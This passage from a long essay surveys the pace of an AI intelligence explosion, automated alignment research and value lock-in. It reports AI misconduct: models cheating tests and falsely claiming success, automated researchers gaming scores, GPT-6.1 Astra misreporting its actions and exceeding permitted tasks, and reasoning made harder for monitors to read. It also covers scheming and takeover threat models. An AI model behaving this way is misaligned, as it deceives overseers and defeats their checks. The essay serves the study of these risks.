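Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is partly arithmetic. If AI makes 90% of a process instantaneous but the other 10% still runs at its old speed, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. If just 1% still runs at its old speed, the limit is a hundred times. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* calls the economic version of this "endogenous dampening", in which each additional AI worker adds less because they are all waiting for the same few people.

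However, the share of tasks that only people can do need not stay the same. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two effects of better software. It lets the same chips do more of the work that AI can already do, and it shrinks the share that only people can do. Only the second effect raises the limit on growth, so an explosion requires AI to keep taking over human tasks as well as doing more of its existing ones. The model leaves out the shortage of chips for experiments. World Commerce Review notes that even if automation moves fast enough to offset the dampening, explosive growth can take many decades when the feedback is only just strong enough.

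Automation is unlikely to go that smoothly. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an answer takes few resources, as in making a program run faster, and least where it takes many, as in designing a new kind of model. Some of the areas where AI helps most also have little room for improvement. If the low-level code that runs on the chips already achieves 50 per cent of what is possible, it can only get twice as good. Progress would then come in a spurt, speeding up while AI works through the parts it is good at, then stalling until AI can help with the rest. Measurements taken during the spurt would show a self-sustaining acceleration, which would be real but temporary.

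Training runs are slow too, and can take three months or more. This limits how quickly one generation of models can follow another, unless developers keep improving one model after its main training or find ways to train new ones much faster. Data may be even scarcer. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even today's pace after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can quickly check whether an attempt worked. Most AI research can be checked this way too, but biology often requires laboratory experiments.

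### Power, factories and customers

The physical limits Thorstad describes apply mostly to chips. Circuits overheat, a new chip factory costs billions, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times the width of an atom. These are good reasons to doubt that hardware will keep improving at its old rate. They are weaker reasons to doubt the software loop, which runs on chips that already exist. An explosion limited by those chips could still be very large, though it is not the kind Thorstad set out to refute.

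If software needs more and more chips, neighbours and voters also limit the acceleration by opposing new data centres. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least twenty American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Adoption is slower still. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work before they benefit much from a new technology. Early figures support this. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

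But AI can speed up AI research without being widely adopted. The companies that build the systems are also the first to use them, and they can put a new model to work on its successor as soon as it is ready. Slow adoption by customers holds this loop back mainly by reducing current and expected revenue, which pays for chips. New medicines and materials would still have to go through experiments, supply chains and regulators.

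### What the measurements show

The best-known measure of acceleration is the time horizon used by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take on a set of mostly software tasks, and a model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. In METR's January 2026 table, the horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. A report by the think tank IFP gives the doubling time as roughly seven months, while METR's January figure for the years since 2024 was 89 days. In May 2026, METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least sixteen hours. It warned that higher figures were unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure no longer works for the most capable models.

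Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, still works. IFP notes that as of August 2026 Epoch's benchmarking showed no recent speed-up, while Anthropic's own benchmarking put its Mythos models on a new, higher trend. AI could still be contributing to research even if the index shows no speed-up, because its help might be making up for ideas that have become harder to find. In that case, progress would have slowed without it.

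Thorstad supports his last premise with studies in which exponentially more computing power produced only steady gains in chess ratings, protein folding and weather forecasts. Epoch's index shows the same pattern, rising about 4.5 points with each doubling of training compute. But steady gains on the index would still be enough for an explosion if every few points doubled the research a system could do.

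The figures from inside AI companies are much larger. Anthropic says that Claude's share of its approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. It also says that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March, meaning that people supervised that work only at a high level. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings, which is a reason for caution. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not necessarily mean more discoveries. Technical workers surveyed by METR thought AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain at about four times. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, AI slowed experienced programmers down.

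The results on whole research projects are mixed. IFP describes an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety where progress could be measured by a score. Claude models improved performance by 97 per cent, and two human researchers improved it by 23 per cent in a similar five to seven days. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) set Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on unpublished questions from papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' own authors rejected both results. Two case studies can't establish much, though they fit the expectation that AI does best where answers are easy to check.

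### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the supply of people and chips stopped growing. Suppose researchers double the efficiency of their algorithms. If that helps as much as doubling computing power, the next model scores about 4.5 points higher on Epoch's index. If each point adds about 15 per cent to research effort, 4.5 points roughly double it. With a return to research of 1, doubling the effort doubles efficiency again, so 15 per cent a point is the threshold at which the loop just sustains itself.

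Nobody has measured the figure directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers report is spread over those 16 points, each point adds about 9 per cent. That is below the threshold, even though the fourfold gain is very likely too high. They conclude that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, though each point probably adds more to research now than it used to.

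The margin between the 9 per cent estimate and the threshold is thinner than it looks, because the threshold depends on the return to research, which is uncertain. Chan and colleagues set this return at 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year. At 1.9, the top of their range, the threshold would be about 8 per cent, and the 9 per cent estimate would exceed it. One newer estimate has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent. Other evidence suggests a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research inputs may be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would mean a lower return. The calculation is most useful for showing which numbers to collect, but only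 the companies know most of them, such as how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI agents.

Chan and colleagues also think that productivity gains are still short of the threshold, but they expect newer systems to close the gap. They say AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it, and cite tentative extrapolations in which it handles months-long projects by mid-2028. The long author list shouldn't count for too much, because it includes Davidson, Eth and Korinek, and the argument relies on the same estimates of r and the same economic models as their earlier work. Two of the other authors work at the companies whose internal figures the paper quotes, so they are well placed to know, but outsiders can't check those figures.

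The technology writer Ramez Naam looked at much the same period in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The two readings are compatible because AI can take over more and more of the steps in research while the hardest steps limit overall progress, as expected from the arithmetic of bottlenecks. They differ on what comes next, but flat results are weak evidence about that, because a bottleneck looks the same a month before it is overcome as it did a year earlier.

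Forecasters also disagree. In a METR pilot study in August 2025, participants estimated the chance that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). In May 2026 Clark estimated a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project, whose original model relied on METR's time horizons, reported slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists the group's November update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

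### A brake that nobody sets

These limits could make a takeoff take years instead of months, and people could use the time. But they would not satisfy the pace condition, because nobody would have chosen the speed. It will depend on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones, which nobody yet knows. Progress will be slow if they predict poorly and may be fast if they predict well.

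A natural limit could also loosen suddenly. If people still do a tenth of the work of AI research, the speed-up can't exceed tenfold. A single new model that could do nine-tenths of the remaining work would raise that limit to a hundredfold. Companies have strong commercial reasons to look for such a model, since whatever slows AI research also slows their products. The shortage of chips is the natural limit that governments could most easily turn into a deliberate one, because chips are physical goods that somebody has to make and sell.

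It may also be hard to tell in time that a limit has stopped slowing AI progress. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that experts disagree about whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or level off. It adds that new data may not settle the disagreement, because each side interprets the data through its own assumptions about how AI research works.

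## Keeping each new generation of AI aligned while progress speeds up

A slower takeoff leaves more time for alignment research. If AI systems soon do most research, they will probably do most alignment research too. The usual plan is for people to align one AI system well enough to trust it as a researcher. That system then helps them align and check a more capable one, which helps with its successor, and so on up to superintelligence.

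Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describe the plan in detail in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). People first confirm that the first system, Agent 0, is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Copies of Agent 0 then work with human researchers on ways to align its successor, Agent 1. This research has to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developers put Agent 1 to work, partly to help assess Agent 2. The hope is that each agent is only a little more capable than the last, so that its predecessor is able to align it.

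People do a shrinking share of the work over time. At first, the agents run experiments, build tests and monitor other models, while people choose the targets and interpret the results. Later, the agents propose new methods, invent the measures of success and draft the safety assessments. People then read the agents' reports much as a funding body reads reports from its projects, and the reports may rely on concepts that no human reviewer knows. People might still approve Agent 15, but they would base that decision mostly on Agent 14's reports.

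### How errors add up over twenty handovers

If each handover from one generation of AI to the next has a 98% chance of preserving the intended aims, independently of the others, the chance that twenty handovers all preserve them is 0.98^20, or about 67%. That leaves about a one in three chance that at least one handover fails.

| Chance that one handover succeeds | All 5 succeed | All 20 succeed | All 50 succeed |
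|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Each handover would have to succeed about 99.5 per cent of the time to give a 90 per cent chance of getting through all twenty. Nobody has measured these probabilities for real AI systems, so the table only illustrates how small risks accumulate.

In this calculation, twenty handovers in one year are as safe as twenty in twenty-five years if each is equally reliable, so going slower helps only if people use the time to make each handover more reliable. Smaller steps are safer only if halving a step more than halves its chance of failure. If it exactly halves that chance, there are forty handovers, each with a 0.99 chance of success, and the chance that all of them succeed is still 0.67. A larger reduction is plausible, because an agent should find it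 easier to examine a successor much like itself, but it is an assumption.

The handovers may also not be independent. For example, researchers might catch some errors later. If they had an even chance at each handover of finding and repairing an earlier flaw, the twentieth system would have the intended aims with probability 0.96. With a one in ten chance of repair, the probability would be about 0.85. Both figures hold only if the flawed system does nothing irreversible before the repair and doesn't obstruct the search for its own flaw.

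The other possibility is that one hidden flaw passes to every successor. A system with a subtly wrong idea of what people want would test the next system against the same wrong idea. Every later handover could then work as intended and still pass on the mistake, with little chance of repairing it.

A shared flaw also casts doubt on the 0.98, which a company would probably base on several checks. If five independent checks each miss a certain flaw one time in five, all five miss it about once in 3,000 cases. But if they miss it for the same reason, they all miss it one time in five. A company that wrongly assumed independence would underestimate the chance that all five miss the flaw by a factor of more than 600.

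### Errors that reviewers would miss

Bowkis and colleagues think this kind of mistake could ruin the plan even if no agent ever schemes. Many tasks in alignment research have no clear criterion of success, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. For example, nobody can safely test a powerful AI by giving it a real chance to do serious harm, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and someone must judge how well these predict the system's behaviour when the stakes are real.

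Combining the evidence is just as difficult. Suppose Agent 5 writes ten papers, each giving some evidence that Agent 6 is not scheming. Together they make a strong case if they are independent, but if all ten assume the same mistaken theory of how AI agents behave, the same error undermines all of them. The safety assessment could then be badly overconfident even though every paper reported its results accurately.

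Human scientists make such mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an aether that carried light waves, although they had little evidence for it. But Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to spot. Training rewards the agents for work that human judges approve of, so the errors that survive tend to be ones the judges miss. Some may also be unlike human errors. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. And agents that share training data and weights are likely to share blind spots.

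AI systems already produce misleading work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of samples. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people can catch many such errors fairly easily today, but they worry about harder tasks, where nobody has a reliable answer to check the work against.

One possible remedy is to train agents on research with checkable answers and hope that the skill carries over to research without them. But nobody can confirm this without being able to judge the harder research. Another is to break a difficult judgement into smaller ones that people can make, for instance by having two AI systems debate a claim. Existing methods for doing this have no good way to combine the answers when their uncertainties are correlated.

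For these reasons, more favorable safety results may not justify more confidence, especially if one family of AI systems produced them all. But we can't infer from this how often a convincing safety assessment would be wrong.

### Safety research against capability research

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a race between two feedback loops. The capability loop is recursive self-improvement. In the safety loop, people use AI systems they can already trust to make the next ones safe, measure the danger, and hold back development when necessary. The safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or restrain it. Carlsmith's safety loop includes alignment research, but AI could also secure the world's software against rogue systems, forecast risks, and help rivals verify that each is keeping an agreement.

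The relative speed of capability and safety research matters more than how fast either one moves. If AI made capability research ten times faster and safety research twice as fast, a year's worth of capability progress would take about five weeks, and safety researchers would do about ten weeks' worth of work in that time. Both fields would have sped up, but each new level of capability would have only a fifth as much safety work behind it as it does now. Human judgement that can't be hurried could be a bottleneck for safety research.

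On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for each day of their own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The same day, Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

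Carlsmith suggests that there may be a "sweet spot" when AI could greatly improve safety but could not yet overpower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. If people can slow development only for a limited time, this might be the best time to do it, because each month would allow much more safety work than a month's pause today. But he admits that the sweet spot may not exist, or that AI may pass through it too quickly for it to be useful. He also thinks people are right to be sceptical of a plan to race towards dangerous AI and slow down only at the last moment.

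His main worries about using AI for safety are that people won't be able to tell good safety research from bad, that misaligned systems will sabotage the research, and that any AI capable enough to help will also be capable enough to take over. He also has the practical worries that AI may learn to do capability research before safety research, that there may be too little time left, and that companies may not invest enough in safety.

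Some critics think the plan has its steps in the wrong order. Carlsmith quotes Leahy and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that people must achieve alignment before they can safely use AI to work on it. He also cites a statement that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares believed in early 2024 that humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first and then let the smarter people work on alignment.

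Carlsmith's follow-up essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, argues that some alignment research is much easier to check than the rest. AI systems could do much of this easier-to-check work and use it to test and improve how people evaluate harder research. This is a good answer to the claim that AI can't help at all until someone has solved alignment. Whether this approach is enough depends on how similar the easier-to-check problems are to the rest.

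### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI adopted a version of this plan in 2023, announcing a new team in *Introducing Superalignment*. The team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, would try to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years. It meant to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then run it on vast amounts of compute. To check that researcher, the team would use other AI systems to help judge its work, search automatically for problems in its behaviour and internals, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether the checks caught them. OpenAI promised the effort 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over the four years.

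OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Both of the team's leaders had resigned, and OpenAI reassigned its roughly 25 members. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to the promised 20 per cent, and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power. One of them said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, but Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, said publicly that it had sometimes struggled for compute.

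The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but it never got far enough to show whether an automated alignment researcher would work. The team's end is therefore mainly evidence for Carlsmith's worry about investment, because safety research had to compete with products for the same chips and a public promise did not protect its share.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

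By 2026, AI systems could do some of the work that OpenAI had planned for. In August, researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program and at Anthropic reported an experiment in which copies of Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train alignment failures out of other models (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). They chose ten failures that researchers already knew how to measure.

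| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States under pressure what it internally treats as false |
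| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal and ignores what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Five automated researchers worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about half an hour, and posted the score for the others to see. They could not train the model to copy a stronger one. A separate program rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities in mathematics, college-level knowledge or instruction following.

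The score was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed. If a model began at 60 per cent on a benchmark and training raised it to 90, the method had closed three-quarters of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined them with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results. Closing 90 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 per cent on another would score 30 per cent overall, whereas a simple average would give 50. A method that made no progress on any one benchmark scored zero overall.

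Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model on a benchmark that the researchers had never seen, and it still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements mostly persisted in simulated conversations that tested for bad conduct.

For comparison, 28 human researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten failures. Each had published on at least one of the ten, and they had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues implemented and scored in the same way. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, the automated researchers closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap,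 and the human ideas closed 20 per cent.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't see how their ideas performed and then improve them. The automated score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck raised it somewhat. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the test for damage to general abilities, but a second attempt might have produced one that did. Researchers at the leading companies, with more time and resources, might also have had better ideas. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the benchmarks, AI searches for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. Each automated researcher costs about $4 an hour, whereas they paid the human researchers $150 an hour.

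In the experiment closest to a real handover, a weaker model aligned a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about sixty hours looking for data to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Its best solution closed 65 per cent of the gap on the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. But the weaker model was only two points behind the stronger one on Epoch's Capabilities Index. The early version had also already received some alignment training, and the result covers only these ten failures.

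The experiment is good evidence that AI can speed up the repair of faults that people already know how to measure. Bowkis and colleagues' argument concerns faults that people can't measure, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their own results may not extend to these. New or rare failures may have no benchmark. Others may appear only when an agent works for days, so each test would take far longer than half an hour. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

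Successors may also work in teams, which can misbehave even if each agent behaves well alone. Another study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

### Less readable reasoning and a shelved model

Chen and colleagues found that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 runs, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods they reported came from these runs. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, but says this may not be true of future models.

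Three days before Pachocki's warning, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI based this finding largely on tests in which it told Astra to avoid detection, so the finding concerns what Astra can do when instructed, not what it usually does. By OpenAI's other measures, Astra was better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, it received roughly half as many flags for serious misconduct.

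The two findings are compatible, but the first makes the second harder to interpret, because a drop in flags may mean either that a model behaves better or that monitors miss more of what it does. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways of checking alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were less troubled by Astra's own reasoning than by the precedent. They feared that other companies would extend the technique OpenAI had used until people could not read their models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

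In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behavior than in its predecessor. The model sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do. It was also better at complex work and less likely to stop before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to train an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its limits.

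So alignment can get worse between generations even when a company is trying to improve it, and the training that makes a model more useful may be partly responsible. But the tests caught the problem before release, which is how a handover is supposed to work. OpenAI still plans to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will look for the root cause and use training that rewards the right conduct. Such training might remove the fault or only teach the model to pass the tests, and OpenAI would need different tests to tell which.

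### The first critical attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares think a record of caught errors is much less reassuring than it seems. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that alignment has to succeed on the first critical attempt. While AI is too weak to overpower humanity, engineers can learn from a failed method and try again, but once an AI is strong enough, a failure would leave nobody to try again. All the testing therefore has to happen beforehand, on systems that never had a real chance to take over. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test as much as they like on the ground but can't bring back for repairs.

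Earlier tests are useful under this argument, but they are run while an AI would lose a conflict with people, and that later changes. An AI that shares people's aims and one that behaves well only because it would lose may act alike in every test. They would start to differ when the second AI expected to win, and by then it would be too late to learn from the difference.

The usual reply is that gradual progress gives developers practice at finding and fixing alignment failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example. When some OpenAI staff began using a model the company had trained for long-running tasks, they saw failures that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. If each generation is only slightly more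 capable than the last, the final round of practice should closely resemble the situation it prepares developers for.

There may not be a single critical attempt at alignment either. Carlsmith points out that vulnerability to AI comes in degrees. A system that could take over only by one difficult route, with the help of many other AIs, is less dangerous than one that could do it alone in a dozen ways. People might get through a series of increasingly risky attempts and learn from each.

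Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubts that the change will be so smooth. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, he argues that AI development has already had several sudden breaks, and that many current trends in AI behavior would reverse at high enough capability, perhaps abruptly. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that trial and error will be enough. It works well in physics because a wrong hypothesis usually does no harm before somebody refutes it, but an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead people to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone found the mistake.

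Much depends on whether the most dangerous faults also appear in weaker systems. Exceeding permissions and misreporting work clearly do, and developers are getting plenty of practice with them. A tendency to wait for a real opportunity to misbehave might not appear, because weaker systems have no such opportunity. Researchers can try to create this tendency by training models to misbehave under certain conditions, as the Superalignment team planned, but they would still have to judge whether the trained tendency resembled one that arose on its own.

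Learning from rehearsals also takes time. OpenAI could investigate GPT-6.1 Astra while its successor was still unfinished. If a new generation arrived every five weeks, the successor might already be in use, and helping to check the next model, before anyone had found the cause of the earlier model's problem.

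## Whose values, and how much time societies need

Even if a company solved alignment, so that its AI did exactly what the company wanted, most people might still reject the result. For example, a ruler with a perfectly obedient army of drones would no longer need soldiers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. The direction condition of a controlled singularity requires an outcome that fits human values, and a developer's wishes represent only a very small part of those values.

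Well-meant instructions have the same problem. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, written for the research group Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine an AI told to obey both the US Constitution and the president. Someone has to decide beforehand what the AI should do if the president orders something that may be unconstitutional, and how sure it must be before it refuses.

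One response is to have the AI work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more about it. Another is to postpone irreversible choices. A third, more modest response is to aim for a society that can still reach a good future, whatever that turns out to be.

### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a superintelligence act on the volition of humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky explains volition with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there. It is actually in box B, so giving him box A would follow his instruction without helping him. Fred's volition is what he would choose if he knew the facts. For humanity, the AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther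 together". It would act only where these predicted wishes agree.

In Yudkowsky's proposal, agreement would depend on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong and clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity could outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60 per cent. Stopping the AI would take less agreement than making it act, because people could not follow the reasons of a much wiser version of themselves. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the AI would call a programmer or shut down. The programmers, whom Yudkowsky calls "ordinary shmucks", would get no larger vote than anyone else.

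The scheme is attractive because nobody has to write down the right values today. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page that Yudkowsky and others edited, gives the hypothetical example of ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence with their own values and getting a future full of glorious deaths in battle.

But somebody still has to decide whose values count, and how much. Arbital proposes giving every living person equal weight, since the boundary is simple and living people are the ones who can object. A commenter there replied that there is an equally good case for including the dead or future generations, or for weighting people by their present influence. Equal weights would also sharply reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, whose cooperation the project would need. AI systems that might be conscious make the question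 harder, because giving each copy a vote would give most of the power to whichever system copied itself fastest.

The proposed safeguards show how hard this choice is to avoid. Suppose that 90 per cent of people, even after long reflection, would approve of a world in which they could own artificial people and hurt them. Arbital's remedy is to let the project's contributors approve or reject the result, with votes based on their predicted wishes and weighted by their contributions. This may be prudent, but it gives the builders the extra vote that the 2004 paper denied them.

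Yudkowsky himself came to think the plan far too difficult for a first advanced AI, which he thought should do some limited task instead. In a 2023 note, he also accepted that Thomas Cederborg had found a flaw in a bargaining scheme the page relied on. In that scheme, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if the bargaining fails. Suppose 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is a hundred times as bad as rule by any other dictator is good. For everyone else, failure then has an expected value of 0.99 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so the 1 per cent could demand nearly everything in exchange for doing no harm. Yudkowsky added that humans of ordinary intelligence probably shouldn't try to build such an AI, even with a long time to think about it.

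### Postponing the irreversible choices

The philosophers Toby Ord and Will MacAskill have argued for a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what is worth having. *What is existential security* describes Ord's three-phase strategy, in which humanity first reaches a state where the risk of losing its future is low and stays low, then reflects, and only then sets about achieving its potential. Ord suggested centuries or more for the reflection, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years. Whole galaxies would recede beyond reach during each year of waiting, but Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, considers the relative loss too slow to justify a rush.

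The economist Robin Hanson rejected the proposal in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021). The proposal's most serious problem is enforcement. Much irreversible change comes from ordinary choices that add up, such as which languages parents teach their children and which customs they drop. Preventing such change for centuries would require an authority with power over nearly everyone, and that authority might be the hardest thing to reverse.

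The problem is much smaller for a short list of postponed decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system, at least for a time or without broad approval. The first settlers of a star system could probably hold it against later arrivals, so the choice is hard to undo. Few organisations could send such probes, and we lose almost nothing today by waiting. MacAskill now thinks the reflection might not take much calendar time, since superintelligence could do much of the thinking.

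### Aiming for a waystation

MacAskill, a moral philosopher, told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) therefore proposes aiming for a "viatopia", an intermediate state that is on track for a near-best future. People lost in the wilderness can head for higher ground even if they don't know their final destination. The equivalent for a society might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, a very low risk of catastrophe, and open debate in which better arguments win over time. A long reflection would be one kind of viatopia.

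MacAskill contrasts aiming for viatopia with planning an ideal society, which has a bad record, and with solving the most urgent problems one by one, which gives no way to rank them when many arrive at once. David Mathers asked in a comment why anyone should be better at describing a viatopia than a utopia. MacAskill's best answer is that some conditions, such as avoiding nuclear war, are useful for almost any aim.

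That answer works less well when the useful conditions conflict, as they do over pace. Abundance and new knowledge are reasons to speed up, while low risk and time for debate are reasons to slow down. MacAskill says a viatopia should help with this choice, but the concept alone doesn't settle it. His formal definition requires only that a society's expected value be at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. If extinction counts as zero, a society with a 60 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 40 per cent chance of extinction would qualify, although it would fail his informal test of very low catastrophic risk.

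Another commenter, Wei Dai, argued that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that their moral views are partly a way of competing for status. More time for reflection would therefore not bring agreement unless they also found a method that nearly everyone trusted. Extrapolated volition has the same problem, because the programmers would have to choose a method of reflection before the AI could apply it.

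### How values get locked in

Value lock-in occurs when one set of values can no longer be revised. Past regimes never fully achieved it because rulers died, their supporters changed sides, and their children came to believe something else. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several ways AI could remove these opportunities for change. A regime could have permanently loyal AI officials and soldiers and copy them unchanged. Better surveillance and lie detection could help it find dissenters early. People might alter their own minds, or their children's, so that a belief becomes much harder to give up. Two countries could have machines enforce a treaty forever, even if both came to regret it.

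Some of these methods also have good uses. The same surveillance might catch a group preparing a biological weapon, and an unbreakable treaty might prevent a war. So people with good intentions could also cause lock-in. A world government with no rival states could use AI to uphold a well-meant constitution, and preserve the mistakes in it for an extremely long time.

Faster progress makes lock-in more likely, partly because it increases the advantage of being first. Suppose two countries follow the same growth path, with one a year ahead. At 3 per cent annual growth, the leader's economy is 3 per cent larger than its rival's. The leader's economy is twice as large if output doubles every year, and sixteen times as large if output doubles every three months. A leader that far ahead could impose its values without persuading anyone. It could also do so before opponents organised, since elections,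 court cases and treaty negotiations would take about as long as they do now.

A slower pace gives opponents more time, but some ways of slowing down can create the same danger. For example, merging all advanced AI development into one project would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would also concentrate a great deal of power.

### A century of progress in ten years

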